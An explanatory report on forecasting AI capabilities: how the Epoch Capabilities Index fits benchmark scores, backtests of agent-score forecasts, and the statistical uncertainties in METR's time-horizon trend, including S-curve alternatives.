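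Within each family for which the researchers knew the compute, S did rise almost linearly with log C. They then used the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores on tests of AI agents, and report that the prediction was precise. Programming ability was the main influence on agents' scores. They also found that several emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve once they plotted enough models, and that they could predict the rise using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

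However, GPT-4 already existed, and its scores on the standard benchmarks were known. Ruan and colleagues used those scores to predict its scores on other tasks. To forecast a model that nobody has trained yet, a forecaster must also predict S, and θ and ν are unknown for a new family.

### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis also needs a nearly full table of scores, which Ruan and colleagues had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, gives a method for tables that are mostly empty. Its data include 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

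The derivation starts from a simple assumption. As models become more capable, their score on a benchmark stays at 0% while the benchmark is too hard for them, then rises in a straight line, and stays at 100% once it is too easy. Rounding off the two corners gives a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

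ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D),

so the log-odds of the score rise in a straight line with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the formula to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so the index's steady rise over time does not come from an assumption in the method.

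Epoch AI's figures for two benchmarks show how to predict a model's score on a test it has not taken. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. For example, a model might score 59% on WeirdML and never have taken ARC-AGI.

1. The odds on WeirdML are 0.59 / 0.41, or 1.44, and their logarithm is 0.364.
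2. Dividing by the slope of 0.08 puts the model 4.55 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at an ECI of about 150.
3. Multiplying 4.55 by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives log-odds of 0.956, which corresponds to a score of 72%.

If luck had raised the WeirdML score to 62%, the prediction for ARC-AGI would have been 78%. A three-point error in the known score becomes a six-point error in the predicted score, because WeirdML's shallow slope makes it an imprecise measure of capability in this range. The index reduces such errors by using many scores for each model. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, and it publishes a range of plausible values with each estimate.

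### How stitching gets round saturation

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The index continues past that point because some models have been tested on both the old benchmark and its harder successor. Suppose a model scores 90% on ARC-AGI and 10% on a new benchmark with the same slope. The model's capability is then 10.5 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty and 10.5 points below the new benchmark's, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 21 points higher than ARC-AGI's, at about 166.

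Two later models then score 50% and 80% on the new benchmark, so their capabilities are about 166 and 173. On ARC-AGI they would score 98.8% and 99.7%, a difference that random error could easily hide. The link between the benchmarks also allows the later models to be compared with much older ones that nobody tested on the new benchmark and that would have scored zero on it.

Linking a new benchmark to the others properly requires scores from several models, because one model's score can't determine both the benchmark's difficulty and its slope. The newest benchmarks have the weakest links. Most models still score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that this probably makes them look harder than they are. Capability estimates for the latest models depend partly on these benchmarks.

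### How much a single number leaves out

Across all scores in that study, the formula is typically off by about 10 percentage points. A straight line with flat ends fits equally well, so the logistic shape is a convenience. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham separately analyzed almost the same data and found a second component, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Predictions from the index alone will have errors of this kind for every model from a developer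 with unusual priorities.

The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. Splitting one benchmark in half would double its weight without changing the questions. The overall trend is less sensitive to the choice. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the fit 100 times, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all of them, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Leading developers might train specifically for the benchmarks on which they publish scores, so the researchers also compared these with benchmarks the developers ignore. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published ones, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but a gap this large could easily have arisen by chance.

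The index predicts at least one outside measure, the time horizon, better than most single benchmarks do. Time horizons come from a separate set of tasks. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The index has only a short record as a forecasting tool. A straight line through the best models' scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year, when growth was faster.

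### Six ways to forecast an agent's score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether a general measure helps to predict the best benchmark score at a future date. They compared six methods, each starting from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some predicted the score directly with an S-curve. Others first predicted a general measure with a straight line, then used an S-curve to predict the score from that measure.

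They used two general measures, the first principal component from Ruan and colleagues and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. On that website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An Elo rating does not saturate, but it is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

For the backtest, the researchers ordered 38 models by release date and split them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, across six benchmarks for models that were the best of their time.

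| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the principal component | Through the Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues had found that predicting loss first made forecasts worse, but here, predicting general capability first made forecasts from release dates better. One likely reason for the improvement is that the two-step methods had more data to learn from. They learned the relationship between general capability and the score from all the models, whereas a direct fit could use only the few models that were the best of their time.

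Release dates produced the most accurate forecasts for the best models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, however, dates had the largest error of any measure, at 14.6 points, because developers release weak models all the time. The researchers suggest that dates work well for the best models because they reflect both growing compute and better algorithms. These comparisons rest on little data. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest gives little idea of the error a year ahead.

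The researchers then forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026, using release date to predict a model's Elo rating and that rating to predict its score. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench sets open-ended problems in machine-learning research, and a score of 1 represents the level of human experts. For the first two benchmarks, they made one forecast for models with simple supporting software and another for the best published setup. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025.

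| Benchmark | Forecast, simple setup | Forecast, best setup | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best setup was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench comparison is less fair, because the forecast assumed little effort to get the most out of each model and the later result covers only five of the seven problems. Even so, the researchers expected AI to match the experts around December 2026, and it did so at least a year sooner. The result fell within their 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

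Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that took part in the study, reported in its summary, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), that some of the authors thought the estimates too conservative. They had fitted the curves mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length, and they expected those trained this way to improve faster. They were right about Cybench and RE-Bench but not about SWE-bench Verified.

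A measure of a model's general capability also does not capture the effect of its supporting software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62.2% with the best public setup.

### One capability or several

These methods all assume that one number captures most of what matters about a model. Zhu tested this on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers. The data, from 6 July 2026, include twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work on a computer's command line), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (other tasks that require tools). Zhu ran the main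 tests on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks measure something that the others do not, and wrote down the hypotheses and passing thresholds before downloading the data. Zhu first ran a factor analysis with three factors. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (the variation that benchmarks share), above Zhu's 50% threshold for a dominant factor.

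A curve based on release date alone explains about half of the variation in this factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted from each score the part that release date predicted and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. Because there were so few models, the 95% interval was wide, running from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With one row for each model instead of several, the share fell by 24.1 points.

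The part tied to release date includes real progress, since later models have better data and training. But a leaderboard that compares models released many months apart largely shows which are newer. A buyer choosing between two models from the same month needs to know the differences that remain after adjusting for release date.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu used a rule called parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The rule kept one factor, both before and after the adjustment for date. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks grouped on one of them, but so did AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge. The three factors also correlated strongly with one another.

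The other approach, used by Zhu, was to hide one economic benchmark at a time and predict its scores from the remaining eleven, testing each prediction on models left out of the fit. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, about a sixth (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench.

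The economic benchmarks have no factor of their own, yet several factors predict them better than one index does. Both results can hold because the tests require different amounts of evidence. Parallel analysis measures a factor's size by its eigenvalue, and with twelve benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 12. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second needed 1.57 to pass, almost two thirds of the remainder, but had only 0.91. That is still four times the average of the remaining eleven, and a pattern of that size can still improve a prediction. The predictive test requires only that the errors shrink by more than chance would explain.

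Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, and the average gain there was slightly larger, at 0.048. This suggests that the whole set of benchmarks contains more than one dimension, and that the economic ones share those dimensions with the rest. A stricter test would have hidden all four economic benchmarks at once, because Zhu's predictions for each could draw on the other three.

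The advantage of several factors also depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum of its inputs and discourages large weights. Elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same gain. The three factors did worse than the single index with two methods based on decision trees, by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting.

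A decision tree sorts models into groups by testing one input at a time, such as whether the first factor is above a certain value, and then predicts the average score of each group. If the hidden score is roughly a weighted sum of three factors, ridge regression has to learn only three weights and a constant. A tree has to approximate the same slope with many small steps, and each fit had only about 77 models to learn from. The single index avoids most of this difficulty because it already combines the factors. Zhu gives a similar explanation, noting that the trees were less accurate than ridge regression even with one input and became even less accurate with three. The reversal therefore probably reflects the use of trees and small samples more than the benchmarks. However, Zhu did not choose a prediction method in advance, which somewhat weakens the positive result.

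Extra factors help a forecaster modestly. A single index already captures about three quarters of the differences in scores, and Zhu was filling in missing scores for existing models, which is easier than predicting scores for next year's models. Several factors are most useful to someone who needs one particular score and has complete results for about a hundred models.

### Prediction from tests that models already pass

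Stitching requires a harder benchmark, which takes time and money to write. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutions, examines whether an old benchmark can still provide information when every model gets the answers right. Two models can reach the same correct answer in very different ways, and a benchmark run leaves a transcript of each attempt, including the model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

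The researchers simulated saturation with past results. They took models from one half-year as references and tried to estimate the capability of models from the next. They treated a problem as saturated if the three best reference models had all solved it, and used only transcripts of correct solutions to such problems. They measured each new model's true capability by its results on the harder problems, which they withheld from the prediction methods.

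The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and judges which comes from the more capable model. Over 16 new models, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts. Neither measures such as transcript length and style nor grading one transcript at a time reliably beat the baseline. Pairwise judging worked best in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics the improvement was not statistically significant. Hiding the models' reasoning made the errors in coding, cybersecurity and science three to four times as large, which is a practical problem because many companies do not reveal their models' reasoning. Even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models tested, including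 GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

The baseline was easy to beat because it gave each new model the average capability of the reference models, as if there had been no progress in half a year. Extending the trend would probably have been more accurate, so the fivefold reduction in error overstates what transcripts add to existing methods.

Pairwise judging also failed when models began to work differently. In early 2025 the models to be judged included reasoning models for the first time, but the reference models were all non-reasoning models. On mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge underestimated all five, by 2.1 to 3.0 units of capability. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was at most part of the problem.

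## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can finish

A capability index ranks models, but a score of 150 doesn't show what work a model can do. METR's time horizons use a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The *New York Times* has compared METR's chart of this growth to Moore's law, as Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-examination of the data.

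### How METR calculates a time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps in a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 mostly covered software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took from one minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute task was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. The remaining seven were eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. A program scores every attempt. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at the human level.

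METR timed its own staff on the shortest tasks and paid outside professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the others. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary mean would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted models' performance better. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

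Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task and p is the model's chance of completing it. A computer chooses h and β separately for each model to match its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

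80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve, but it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the curve predicts these success rates:

| Task length | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
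| Predicted success | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 23% |

This model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It completes less than two-thirds of one-hour tasks and almost a quarter of eight-hour ones. Its 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, which is typical of the models in the original study, where the ratio was between four and six.

The 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, explains that doing better on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve. Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair.

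### What a two-hour horizon means

A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a METR task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

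A model with an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks fell into each group could predict its results much better than someone who knew only the horizon.

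The human in the comparison is also a newcomer to the job, such as a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a handful of real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

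A firm using a model with a two-hour horizon therefore cannot hand over all its two-hour tasks. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

### Growth since March 2025

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it has grown from H₀ to

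H = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about one hour. The formula gives very different results for November 2026, 20 months later, depending on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

In the original trend, the length of tasks AI can finish doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Later estimates put the doubling time at roughly four months for models released since 2023, and METR's November 2026 update puts it at 3.6 months. In that update, Kinniment and colleagues also report that public models now reach up to 27 hours, almost four times what the seven-month trend predicts. Kwa and colleagues had warned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had little confidence in a faster trend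 based on only seven models.

The 27 hours are also well short of 47. Growth from 1 hour to 27 is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The 3.6-month figure could still be right, because a line fitted to many models need not pass through the first or the last of them. METR plots horizons against release dates, so if the best model came out two months before the update, the same growth took 18 months, or 3.8 months per doubling. A forecaster who started from o3, which had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025, would instead get a doubling time of 5.1 months.

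The comparison has a more serious weakness, which is that the figures of 1 hour and 27 hours come from different sets of tasks.

### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had already shown how much this can matter. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

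| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

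Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Over 20 months, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 13, and one of 131 days by 25, so a forecaster using largely the same models would have predicted a horizon almost twice as long after the revision.

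METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It had also switched testing software, but found that this explained only a small share of the changes. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is a weaker check than it seems because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

By May 2026 the expanded set was also too easy, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers can be checked, and models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Kinniment and colleagues published the new doubling time with robustness checks, diagnostics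 of the time-horizon fit and an appendix on how they timed people and estimated difficulty.

### Estimates near the top of the range

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by bootstrapping. It draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, recalculates the horizon, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For most models, the interval has run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, but the first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. Kwa wrote that he did not know whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The January revision added 17 long tasks, which reduced the upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

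There are so few long tasks that a handful can change a strong model's result. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated horizons without the 34 tasks METR had made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

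Failures on easy tasks can even raise a strong model's measured horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Results on very long tasks would normally limit this effect, but the January set had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

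A mistake in METR's calculation had a similar effect. Until March 2026 its software penalised steep curves, and correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry also tried about a dozen other reasonable ways to fit the curve. Across these fits, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

These problems affect estimates for single models more than the trend. If the tasks in one length band happen to be easy for AI, every model gets a longer horizon, so comparisons between models are more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest. *How to game the METR plot* includes a complaint that there is too little data for reliable conclusions and a reply that many different curves still give exponential growth.

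More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

### Errors in the human times

Many of the human times are estimates. In the January set, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the times across all 228 tasks were estimated. Barry compared measured and estimated times with a better estimate of each task's true length. About 80% of single measured times were within a factor of three of that better estimate, and 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four.

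Random errors of this size make the best models' 50% horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam are likely to include some who were lucky. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but he could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

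Kwa replies that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Suppose every long task really takes half as long as METR thinks, so that the best horizon in November 2026 was 13.5 hours, not 27. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and growth from there to 27 hours is 15.6 doublings. Halving the final horizon removes one doubling, which lengthens the average doubling time by only 7%. Since March 2025, however, there have been only 4.75 doublings, and removing one raises the doubling time from 4.2 months to 5.3. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a similar warning, that systematic errors on long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

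This kind of distortion probably affected another benchmark. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. Annotators guessed the human times for SWE-bench Verified, and they particularly underestimated how long contractors need for the easiest problems. This shortened the weaker models' horizons more than the stronger models' and made growth look faster. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that METR's later comparison of trends across several fields has the same weakness. Many of its human times are guesses too, so the similar trends might partly reflect shared errors.

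Even an exact human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can do some very long human tasks quickly. To test the measure overall, Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, and their curves predicted withheld results better than METR's. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

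Kwa and colleagues suggest one possible reason in the original study. Their recordings show that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The flat stretch mainly affects comparisons with models such as GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. Growth since March 2025 has been above that stretch, where difficulty again rises roughly with the logarithm of human time.

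### Failed human attempts and the November 2026 reanalysis

METR also leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long tasks take people. In the largest collection of tasks, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, so discarding that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. The bias is greatest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeeded.

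Kwa and colleagues excluded the contractors' failed attempts because many had causes that do not apply to AI, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. The pay also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up and switch to a task that would earn them more. The researchers calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They considered this figure artificially low.

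*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes comparing models with the human success rate at each task length. If people complete fewer than half of the longest tasks, requiring a model to complete half of them sets a higher standard than people meet. METR's trend would then understate how quickly AI is approaching human performance. The proposed comparison depends heavily on the quality of the human data.

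ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, measured how much the errors in human times matter for the final results. METR's calculation treats each task length as exact. The reanalysis instead allowed for failed attempts, for averages based on only a few people and for tasks where METR had no successful attempt. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain:

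| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by a little over four months, which is modest. The same error matters more to someone deciding which tasks to give a model today, because a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 hours or 62.

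The effect of a small error in the doubling time also grows with the length of the forecast. If the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the formula predicts a horizon of 33 or 72 hours after 20 months, instead of 47.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it recorded shorter times for those tasks than its other contractors would have needed. The longest horizons would then be underestimated relative to the shorter ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

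## What can speed up or slow down the trend

METR's seven-month trend had fitted six years of results well, but by November 2026 the best public models had reached almost four times the time horizon it predicted. The trend failed because the causes of progress had changed, and a line fitted only to release dates and time horizons doesn't account for those causes.

### The causes behind the line

Training compute is the easiest cause to track. It has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of a factor of three a year in pre-training and up to ten across the whole development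 process. Some of the progress credited to algorithms comes from data. Better filtering of web text probably helps only once, but developers can keep producing new problems for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning became much more important with the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024. These models also do better when they think longer before answering, which takes computing power too. Li writes in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity for running AI agents grew much faster over that year than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

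*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains the figures for a rough estimate of what a slowdown in compute would do. Its researchers model capability as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and find that b rises by about 0.30 a year. If F grows fivefold a year, compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 units a year that they measured for the best models. If compute only doubled each year, progress would fall to 0.41 units, and if compute stopped growing it would fall to 0.30.

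These estimates are uncertain. The estimate for algorithms alone ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, depending on which Llama family is used. The formula also treats the two causes as independent, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models. If so, a halt in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress.

### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

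Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve. If a time horizon starts at h₀, doubles every d months at first and can never exceed a ceiling K, a logistic curve gives its length after t months as

h = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d)).

The table compares an exponential with two such curves. All three start at one hour and initially double every four months.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 100 hours | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours |
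|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 24 | 64 | 39 | 60 |
| 32 | 256 | 72 | 204 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

An S-curve bends when it reaches half its ceiling, which happens in month 27 for the lower curve and month 40 for the higher one. Even at the bend, it is still about half as high as the exponential. METR's intervals for a single model typically run from half to twice the estimate, so one measurement could hardly distinguish the curves before the bend. Data from before the bend also contain almost no information about the height of the ceiling.

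### The S-curve of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that METR's data support an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. A single S-curve closely fitted the 15 models that had been the best of their time, the latest from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

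They also proposed a model with two waves of progress:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The model treats each wave of progress, first from base models and then from reasoning, as an S-curve over release dates, and applies the reasoning term only to reasoning models. The fit put the bend for base models on 21 November 2024 and the bend for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The argument is that total progress looked exponential because reasoning took over just as the gains from larger models and more data were running out, and that progress would level off without another breakthrough of that size. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

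| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

This comparison favours the S-curves less than it appears to. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. The table uses errors in the horizon itself, where a 10% miss on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as one on a two-minute horizon. In the last row, the model with two exponentials does worse than METR's single exponential, even though it nearly matches that curve when γ₂ is close to zero. It could not have done worse if the researchers had fitted it to minimise the error in the table. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.
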